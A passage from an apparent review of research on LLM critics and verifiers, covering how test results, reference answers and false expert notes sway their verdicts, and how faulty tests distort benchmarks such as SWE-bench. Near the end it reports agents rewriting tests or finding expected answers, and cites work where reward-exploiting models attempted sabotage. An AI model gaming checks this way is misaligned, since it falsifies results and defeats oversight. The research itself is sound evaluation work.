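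Seeing the test results lowered the critics' false rejection rate from 16.0% to 14.4%. When each critic's verdicts on the same programs were compared, the reduction was 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.4 to 2.7). Without the results, the critics accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs, and with them that share fell by half a point. Critics given the long prompt and the results still made more false rejections than critics asked only for a verdict and given no results. The first version of the evidence contained errors affecting 389 programs, so Farrag corrected them and repeated those reviews. On the programs whose evidence was correct from the start, the false rejection rate fell by 1.9 points.

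After Farrag corrected the labels, the reduction shrank to 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.5. On programs originally labelled correct, showing critics the results changed 96 rejections to acceptances and 57 acceptances to rejections, a net movement of 39 towards acceptance. The corrected figures leave out 79 of these programs that turned out to be defective, and the net movement on the rest is only about 8. The defective programs therefore account for roughly 30 of the 39, which may explain why the reduction shrank. On balance, seeing the passing examples seems to have led critics to drop valid objections to those programs.

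Seeing the test results did not make the stronger critics reject fewer correct programs. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same false rejection rate with and without the results, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with them. Some of Opus's answers in the two conditions came through different software. On the pairs where both answers came through the same software, the rise was 1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

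According to Farrag's summary of *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026), telling two critics that all tests had passed did not significantly change their judgements.

### Why the same kind of evidence has such different effects

How far a passing result ought to move a critic depends on how often defective work passes as well. Let p be the probability that the critic gives to the work being correct before it sees the result, and let q be the share of defective work that would pass. If correct work always passes, the probability after a pass should be

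p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose a critic gives a piece of work a probability of p = 0.6 of being correct, then learns that it passed a test that all correct work passes. Let q be the share of defective work that also passes. If q = 0, the critic should become certain that the work is correct. If q = 0.5, its probability should rise to 0.75. If q = 1, the result is uninformative and the probability should stay at 0.6.

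In Guo and colleagues' study, q was zero by definition. The printed examples in Farrag's study were a much weaker check, since a program can handle two or three ordinary inputs and still fail on an empty list or a very large number. Researchers studying patch correctness usually start with patches that have already passed the available tests and try to determine which are correct. If Zhan and colleagues did the same, q was 1 and the critics were right to ignore the statement.

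The value of q also depends on what the critic already knows, because q should be counted only among the defective work that the critic hasn't recognised by reading. A good critic can trace a ten-line function on the examples in the requirement, so the buggy programs that still look right to it are mostly those that pass the examples. For this critic, q is close to 1 and the printed results add little. Nobody can trace a large project's test suite in the same way, and Guo and colleagues' critics hadn't seen the official tests, so the result gave them information they could not have worked out.

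Farrag's critics also had less room to improve, since they caught more than 99% of the buggy programs unaided. His models were newer and the programs far shorter, so the two studies differ in more than the strength of the evidence. The explanation based on strength of evidence fits their results but has not been tested directly.

An older paper, *PatchZero* (2023), also found that test information helped a critic. StarCoder 7B, a small code model, judged patches written by automatic repair tools. It did better on every performance measure when given the tests that had exposed the bug and a record of which code they covered than it did alone. The tests showed which behaviour the patch had to change, which a 7B model of that period probably couldn't have inferred from the code.

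### Judging with and without a reference answer

For questions with a short correct answer, the usual check is a reference answer. With a reference, the critic does not have to solve the problem itself, which was the main source of error for a critic that accepts only answers matching its own. It still has to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much seeing a reference answer helps. It paired each of 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, drawn from 41 sources, with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled the responses to each question. Twelve models then judged all 2,000 responses, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the twelve models.

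| Critic | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Eleven of the twelve critics were more accurate with the reference, by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. For Qwen3 32B, the error rate fell from 21.1% to 4.2%. Qwen3 4B with the reference was 12 points more accurate than the much larger Qwen3 235B without it. The smallest Llama model scored below chance in both conditions, so it evidently could not use the reference. Because these figures combine both kinds of error, they don't show whether the critics improved by catching more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

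Models trained specifically to score responses didn't make up for the lack of a reference answer. Yan and colleagues had several such models score the two responses to each question. The best model gave the correct response the higher score in only 78% of pairs.

As with the official tests, the labels depend heavily on the check, because a response counts as correct if it agrees with the reference answer. But here a simple script can't replace the critic. Math-verify, a widely used program for comparing mathematical answers, was right on only 67% of the responses, and it did little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers. A critic can recognize that (x − 1)(x + 1) equals x² − 1, or that "Paris" and "the French capital" name the same city.

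Critics also make mistakes when comparing answers with a reference. Yan and colleagues found that they often rejected correct lists whose values were in a different order from the reference, and equivalent formulas that hadn't been simplified. GPT-4o judged 98% of single-choice answers correctly but only 78% of equations. When Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems using different critics to supply the reward, the more accurate critics produced clear gains, while weak ones could leave the model worse than before.

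A harder version of the benchmark contains 1,000 responses on which five capable critics had split three to two, even though they were shown the reference answer. A critic that rejected every response would score 70.9%, because that share of them were wrong. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Llama 4 Scout 48.5%. Llama 4 Scout's score is low partly because it was one of the five critics used to select the responses, and at least two of those five misjudged each response. GPT-OSS 120B, which was not used in the selection, scored 87.9%.

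All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models can solve more of these questions themselves, so a reference presumably helps them less. It should still help a lot on questions they can't solve, if the reference is correct.

### Giving the critic the rules

Many tasks have written rules but no test suite or reference answer. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether a critic judges better when it can read those rules. The tasks came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 episodes and recorded every change to the database. A critic read the transcripts, with and without the company's policy document, and judged whether the agent had done its job.

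In 11 episodes, the agent made a forbidden change. The critic passed 10 or 11 of these whether or not it had the policy, and a stronger critic still passed 6. A simple rule that used no model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. Eleven cases are few, but the contrast is consistent with the results above. A critic given a policy document must still find the relevant clause, work out what it requires and notice that the agent did something else. The rule's output, like a failed test, makes those steps unnecessary. However, someone must specify in advance whether a change should happen, which is easy in a benchmark and harder in a live service.

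The critic agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of cases. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would have exposed almost none of its errors.

Im also tried adding gates, extra checks meant to keep the agent from making bad changes, but they did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. A possible cause, based on the records, is that the evidence summary given to the gates left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gates turned down valid requests.

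## Whether critics examine the evidence they are given

Most of the evidence in the experiments above was true, though some notes were misleading. In ordinary use, a critic may also receive a tool's warnings, an earlier reviewer's opinion or an outdated record, and some of this will be wrong. To use such evidence well, the critic has to obtain what is relevant, judge whether each claim is true, and keep to its conclusion when someone contradicts it. A critic can obtain the relevant evidence and still fail at the other two steps.

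*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that reviewed an agent's attempt to add 200 customer records to a database. The critic queried the database, found all 200 records and accepted the work with a confidence of 0.99. In a second run, the prompt included a false note that an expert had found the work unsuccessful. The critic ran similar queries, found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then rejected the work, explaining that it deferred to the expert.

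A critic defers when it shifts its verdict towards a claim it was given, whether or not the claim is true. Some deference is useful, since an earlier reviewer may have noticed something the critic missed. Experiments therefore need to compare how critics respond to true and false claims.

### False assurances and false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) made this comparison with C and C++ functions. They used 916 pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset that matches functions containing a security flaw with their repaired versions. Eleven model configurations judged whether functions were vulnerable. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, produced notes about risky operations such as reading from an array. Some notes stated that a check protected the operation, and others that a check was missing.

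Liu and Gao kept each function the same and changed only the notes, in six conditions:

- no notes
- all the analyser's true notes
- only true notes about operations affected by the repair
- only true notes about other operations
- for a vulnerable function, false assurances that the missing check was present
- for a repaired function, false alarms that a check was missing or gave no protection

A critic could tell that the notes were false by reading the function. For example, one false assurance cited a check on line 12, but that line contained only `return -1`.

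True notes hardly helped, raising accuracy by 0.02 for the two DeepSeek configurations tested with all the notes (for one, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.07). Unlike the official test results in Guo and colleagues' study, these notes mostly described code that the critic could already see and understand.

False assurances had a larger effect. Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes differed. Deepseek-chat caught 75% of vulnerable functions with the true notes and 64% with the false assurances. The catch rate fell significantly for four of seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

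False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. When given false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The alarm led it to examine the operation, where it found the supposedly missing check. It disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. Most of the other models showed a similar difference. When given an assurance, they often repeated it as fact and went on to another part of the function.

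### Measuring deference in both directions

Accuracy alone can hide deference. A critic that already calls 95% of functions vulnerable can move only another 5 points in that direction, so a false alarm will appear almost harmless. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

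Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

If a critic calls 25% of vulnerable functions safe without a false assurance and 36% safe with one, Δ_assurance is 0.11. A negative shift means the false note moved verdicts in the opposite direction from its claim. The value of A is zero when both kinds of false note move verdicts equally, and positive when assurances move them more.

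Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they fixed the analysis before testing it on seven new models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean value of A was 0.16 (95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.24). The measure still depends partly on how far a critic's verdicts can shift. Neither kind of false note affected kimi-k2.6, which called most functions vulnerable.

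The effect of false assurances also varied with the sample. They barely affected qwen-plus on the first set of functions, but lowered its catch rate from 89% to 78% on a later set. A critic that resists false assurances on one sample may still be misled by them on another.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

One possible reason for the difference is that false assurances are harder to refute. A critic can expose a false alarm by finding a check that exists, but to expose a false assurance it may have to establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to verify each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could therefore usually recognise a false assurance, but it often didn't verify the claims during the full review.

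The gap was larger for whole functions. Across 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model rejected every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the repaired ones. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a checking step can discard good evidence along with bad.

Instructions within the review prompt worked poorly. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's catch rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the idea. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Printing the source line that contradicted a false note did not change how often the model was misled.

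The more successful remedy used two calls. In the first, the model checked every claim against the code and quoted the lines that showed whether it was true. In the second, it reviewed the function using the remaining notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's catch rate when the notes gave false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but this gain was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison on other functions, removing the contradicted claims without listing them helped only half as much as listing them.

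### When a record leaves something out

A critic can also defer to a record that contains no false statement. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied answers that cited internet technical standards. An answer was wrong if a newer standard had replaced the one it cited. The critics saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, with any explicit statement of the replacement removed from the summaries. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record of replacements.

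Given a correct record, each of the four critics caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each critic caught.

| Critic | Documents only | Incomplete record | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
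|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not get the critics to catch the errors they had started missing. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 10. The critics treated the lack of an entry as evidence that the document was current, although the documents they were given suggested otherwise.

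Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it had gaps, restored most of the catches for three of the critics but also brought back their false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing, all of which the record correctly listed as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these when it had only the documents, to none with the record, and to 8 again after the warning. The warning seems to have made it ignore the record, since comparing the record with the documents would have given it no reason to become more suspicious of these standards.

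### Critics that can investigate for themselves

Brown and colleagues gave their critics tools that might help them detect false claims. The critics could read the agent's full record of work and, depending on the task, run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The tasks came from five datasets, and an independent check was used to determine whether each agent had succeeded. Each critic judged a piece of work three times, and the majority judgment counted as its first verdict. It then judged the same work three more times with an added note, attributed to an expert, that contradicted this verdict.

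The note was false when the first verdict was right and true when it was wrong. The rates below pool the counts that Brown and colleagues report for the five datasets.

| Critic | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
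| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate critic without notes, and false notes overturned nearly 40% of its correct verdicts. Across combinations of critic and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet's rate may be low partly because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the datasets, including the largest. A much weaker note, in which someone who had only skimmed the work expressed a doubt, still overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

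Every critic followed true notes more often than false ones, so the notes did not simply replace its judgement. The difference may partly arise because a critic is probably less certain of its wrong verdicts and so changes them more readily. *Who Makes the Decision?*, a 2026 audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites work that recommends assessing critics on how selectively they trust notes, not only on how well they resist false ones. A critic could resist every false note by ignoring all notes, but it would then learn nothing from the true ones.

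Whether deference helps depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose that a share w of the notes that contradict a critic are true. If the critic follows a share h of the true ones and a share d of the false ones, its accuracy on this work changes by

wh − (1 − w)d.

At the rates in the table, the contradicting notes would improve Opus's accuracy only if more than 37% of them were true, and Sonnet's only if more than 25% were. In the experiment, about a quarter of the notes each model received were true, because about a quarter of its first verdicts were wrong. Opus therefore lost 14 points of accuracy, while Sonnet stayed about level.

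### How investigation goes wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful reversals into three types. In one, over-trust, the critic investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the note. The database review described earlier is an example. Over-trust caused 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's.

A critic hallucinates when it invents evidence or a requirement. In one case, an agent had correctly sorted nine files into folders by size. After seeing a false note that the work had failed, the critic confirmed the sorting but decided that the agent must have used the wrong directory, even though the critic's own commands had shown that the directory was correct.

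A critic under-investigates when it stops too soon. In one case, an agent that had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees built its own table of 12 rows and analysed that instead. When the critic was given no note about the work, it made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25% complete. When it was given a false note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and scored the work 95% complete.

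A panel of three models assigned these types, and people checked 97 of the reversals. They classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The panel had classed almost three times as many of those 97 as hallucination, so its figures for that type are probably too high.

Harmful reversals were more common in longer investigations by the two Claude models. The correlation between the number of turns and a harmful reversal was 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, while it was negative for the two open models. This doesn't prove that investigating causes reversals, because the critics chose how long to work, and a conflict between the note and the evidence may itself have prolonged the search. But the result gives little reason to expect that allowing more tool calls would stop these critics from deferring.

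Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet. The most effective was a single instruction to distrust any earlier verdict and reach an independent conclusion. With this instruction, false notes overturned 5% of the critic's correct verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. At those rates, the instruction improves accuracy only if fewer than about 42% of the notes that contradict the critic are true, so it could do harm where earlier reviews are good. Its benefit may also be smaller in practice, since Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the critic would see.

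### Why the studies disagree about direction

Liu and Gao found that false assurances did more harm than false alarms. Brown and colleagues found the reverse on four of their five datasets, where false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. On the database tasks, for example, the rates were 61% and 34%. On the fifth dataset, SWE-bench Verified, false claims of success overturned more correct verdicts, at 36% compared with 21% for false claims of failure.

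The kind of claim may explain this. Liu and Gao's alarms concerned particular operations, so the critic knew where to look and could refute an alarm by finding the check. In Brown and colleagues' main experiment, the expert wrote that some requirements were unmet but didn't say which. A critic would have to confirm every requirement to refute that, but would need to find only one unmet requirement to refute a claim that the work is complete. So in both studies, the more harmful claim tended to take more work to refute.

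If critics check alarms because alarms make specific claims, they should treat alarms and assurances alike when the notes are bare verdicts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked functions, also from PrimeVul, as safe or vulnerable, without giving a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the harmless ones when the label was "vulnerable" rather than "safe". For Llama 3.3, the increases were 41 and 45 points. GPT 5.2 instead flagged 9 and 11 points fewer.

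The label changed how readily each of these models flagged code, by roughly the same amount whether or not the code was vulnerable. That fits the idea that the critics in Liu and Gao's study checked alarms because the alarms were specific, but doesn't explain why bare claims of failure did more harm in Brown and colleagues' study. These figures compare the two labels only with each other, so they don't show which label moved verdicts further from what they would have been with no label.

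In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet to mark which types of error appeared in failed work, and told it that someone had already found certain types. Sonnet marked the most additional error types when the source was an expert and the fewest when it was another model, but a claim with no named source also had a large effect. Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the error types it had previously left unmarked when the note asserted that they were present, compared with 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them. A team that wants to pass on a suspicion would therefore do better to phrase it as something to check.

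The strength of the contrary evidence may explain the SWE-bench exception. Brown and colleagues suggest that a critic is less easily persuaded to disregard a passing test than weaker evidence, and the work in that dataset often included passing tests. The studies also used different baselines. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true ones, while Brown and colleagues compared false notes with no note. Neither study varied direction and specificity together, so the explanation based on specific claims remains plausible but untested.

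Some claims hardly affect critics' judgments. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,100 combinations of coding agent and software issue, in which critics saw either a patch alone or the patch with the agent's closing message. For the three critics tested, the message raised the average false acceptance rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Agents usually describe their work as finished whether or not it is correct, so the message may have given the critics very little information.

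### Overriding a reference answer

Critics can also trust a supplied source too little. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones to test what happens when a reference conflicts with what the critic believes. For example, if the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the critic was supposed to accept "Jens Lehmann" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

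Many of the 13 critics did not reliably follow the reference answer they were given when it was replaced with a false one. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacement answers, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The critics' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5 lost less than 3 percentage points on each of the four question sets. Larger size alone did not prevent the drop in accuracy, but a version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

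The drop seems to occur because the replacement conflicts with what the critic already believes. It almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used the critic's own wrong answer as the replacement. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly, where a critic probably has weaker beliefs.

All the replacement references were false, so a critic that overrode them had the facts right but failed at its task. In practice, overriding a reference could expose a mistake in an answer key, but it could also lead a critic with outdated training data to reject a correct new answer.

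Prompting solved only part of the problem. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 49 to 34 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, apparently because it then relied more on its own beliefs. When the replacements were more plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop instead.

The critics in this experiment could return only "correct" or "incorrect", so they had no way to report that an answer matched a reference they believed was wrong. Shah and colleagues added an option to their own test that let critics report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors that the incomplete record concealed, but had caught only one of them without it. The other three critics used it at most three times each.

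## Checks that are incomplete or wrong

Guo and colleagues' study used the official test results as its labels, so those results were correct by definition. Ordinary test suites can be wrong, so when a test result conflicts with a critic's verdict, either may be at fault. A team that always trusts the test will sometimes accept broken work or discard good work.

### How an executable oracle fails

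Some checks don't run properly. Farrag found that the code Jin and Chen had released for running programs counted start-up time towards each program's time limit. On a busy computer, this made many correct programs fail their own tests. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) for separating valid failures from failures of the check itself. A crashed server or a missing software package is no evidence against a patch.

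Other checks run properly but test too little. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to work out a general rule from examples. The checker tested answers only on the examples the models had already seen, so it rewarded models that simply listed those examples.

A check can also require an incorrect output or a detail that isn't in the task description. It then fails correct work and may pass work that contains the same mistake.

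Finally, the system under review may be able to tamper with the check. A coding agent that can edit files might rewrite the tests or find the expected answers. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the agent could change those too. The remedy is to restrict what the agent can access. Tampering during training may also lead to other harmful behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit their rewards in coding environments went on to attempt sabotage.

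### What a pass is worth

If correct work always passes, the formula already given for a critic that learns of a pass also shows what a pass is worth to a team. Let π be the share of work that is defective and s the share of defective work that the tests catch. The chance that passing work is correct is then

(1 − π) / ((1 − π) + π(1 − s)).

With π = 0.4 and s = 0.8, 60 correct pieces and 8 defective ones pass out of every 100, so the chance that a passing piece is correct is 60/68, or 0.88. On a harder task, where 90% of attempts are defective, the same tests pass 10 correct pieces and 18 defective ones, and the chance falls to 0.36. A pass is therefore less trustworthy on a task that an agent usually gets wrong.

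Tests that check too little mainly weaken the evidence from a pass. Real tests also fail some correct work, and this excess strictness mainly weakens the evidence from a failure. Let r be the share of correct work that fails. A failure then works like a critic's rejection, so the formula for justified rejections gives the chance that failing work is defective. With r = 0.1 and the original values of π and s, that chance is 0.84, compared with 1 if correct work never failed. The chance that passing work is correct falls only from 0.88 to 0.87.

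The value of s depends on the defects in the work as well as on the test suite. A model trained against a set of tests learns to avoid the defects they catch, so the tests miss a larger share of the defects that remain.

### When the label is wrong

Farrag's replication shows how much these faults can distort a study of critics. Part of Jin and Chen's data came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python tasks. Each task had three assertions inside a function called `check`, but the released code never called that function. Any program that loaded without an error therefore passed, including all 533 reference programs and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

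Running one program known to be wrong would have exposed this mistake, whereas confirming that the reference programs passed could not. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 software tasks, builds a test with known-wrong code into each grader. The reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing must score 0. Nearly half the tasks also have alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. The alternative patches can reveal that a grader is too strict, and the lazy ones that it checks too little.

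After checking the labels with stronger tests, Farrag examined all 135 remaining reference programs that at least one reviewer had rejected under the longest prompt. He already knew that 38 were defective. He confirmed defects in another 39 by running counterexamples taken from the reviews and the written requirements. A reviewer had named the defect in 29 of those 39. He found no defect in 23 programs, judged 29 ambiguous and left the earlier classification of 6 unchanged.

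Many of the new defects were in Java translations, where a number too large for its type can wrap round to a wrong value. In 22 of the 39 programs, the only defect appeared at such a numeric limit, which some programmers might excuse. Other defects were more clearly errors, such as one in an MBPP task that asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. The reference program, which had passed the stronger checks, also wrongly returned 6 for 7.

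Farrag found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that his first audit had labelled correct. A perfect reviewer would have rejected all 79, which would have given it a false rejection rate of 19% under the original labels. The real reviewers averaged 10.6% when they gave only a verdict. Even if the 29 programs with faults only at numeric limits are counted as correct, the perfect reviewer's rate would be 12%. Some of a critic's apparent errors can therefore be errors in the check used to score it.

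The reviewers' proposed fixes also exposed bad labels. In 82 cases, a fix and the supposedly correct Python program gave different outputs on a generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in 2. But the reviewers also made mistakes. Where Farrag found no defect in the program or left it as ambiguous, 35 of 121 fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

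### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Larger software projects have the same problem. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed an issue, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed the developers' full test suite.

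To find faults that those tests also missed, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which asks a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times with both and discards tests whose results vary. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

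One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The developers fixed the check for imaginary coordinates, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The patch removed the false error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

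Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points. The true share may be higher, since they could not tell whether most of the patches they inspected were correct. Shen and colleagues later estimated a higher share for Django, a sixth of passing patches.

SWE-bench tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentioned, so a correct patch without a function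 of that name failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One SymPy task described a single issue, but its tests covered three.

These were among the hardest problems in the benchmark, so the rate doesn't apply to all 500. The faulty problems still make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

Hidden requirements also favor models that have memorized details of the solution. On one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced the parameter from memory and matched it to the right version of Django. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the official fixes or exact details of the task descriptions.

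OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can use them to rescore models or critics. He argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset.

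### Choosing patches by testing and by reading

An imperfect test suite can still be useful alongside a critic with different weaknesses. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent write 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of choosing among the patches.

The test-based method first ran the project's existing tests and removed patches that broke more of them than the others did. A model trained to write tests then produced new ones for the issue, and the method chose the patch that passed the most. The reading-based method used a 14B model trained to judge whether an agent had succeeded. It read the issue, the agent's record and the patch, and the patch's score was the probability it gave to "yes".

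| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Reading alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reading with existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reading with existing and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection from 26 patches | 64.4% |

Either method alone closed about 30% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection. Together they closed 55%.

The generated tests often left patches tied. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the unrepaired code or failed on the official fix. A few were what Jain and colleagues call toxic tests, which pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of issues. Even one can matter when so few tests separate the patches. If only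 two tests in ten do and one of them is toxic, the patches tie because each passes one of the two.

The reading model seldom produced ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's record. A version trained on the patch alone solved 37.6% of issues instead of 42.8%. The drop doesn't prove that the model was biased, because some of the record, such as command output, is legitimate evidence. However, when Jain and colleagues looked at one wrong acceptance, most of the model's attention was on the agent's own statements that its fix worked.

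The combined method kept only the patches with the highest reading scores, then added each patch's reading score to the number of tests it had passed. The reading score is between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that passed the same number of tests. Without the first step, the result fell to 49.8%, probably because dropping low-rated patches had limited the harm from toxic tests. All these figures count a patch as correct if it passes SWE-bench's official tests, so the faults described above affect them too.

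### Tests as a limit on training

Developers also use tests to filter training data, keeping only the solutions that pass. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, using a 7B model trained partly on 70,000 synthetic coding examples. Another model had written both the solutions and the tests. The quality of the data depends on how well the tests recognise correct solutions, a limit the researchers call a verification ceiling.

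Better tests improved the trained model. When the model writing the tests was also given a candidate solution and told to cover edge cases, the trained model solved about 3 percentage points more benchmark problems on its first attempt. Requiring solutions to pass two tests of the same quality instead of one also added 3 points, but requiring three or four made the trained model worse. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

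Faulty tests could explain this. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a correct solution passes four tests 66% of the time. If the chance is 30% on harder problems, it passes only 24% of the time. The filter would then remove hard problems even when their solutions were right.

Programmers reviewed the simplest kind of test for 300 examples. They judged 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The experts' tests may have had gaps too, so some of the solutions that passed them were probably wrong.

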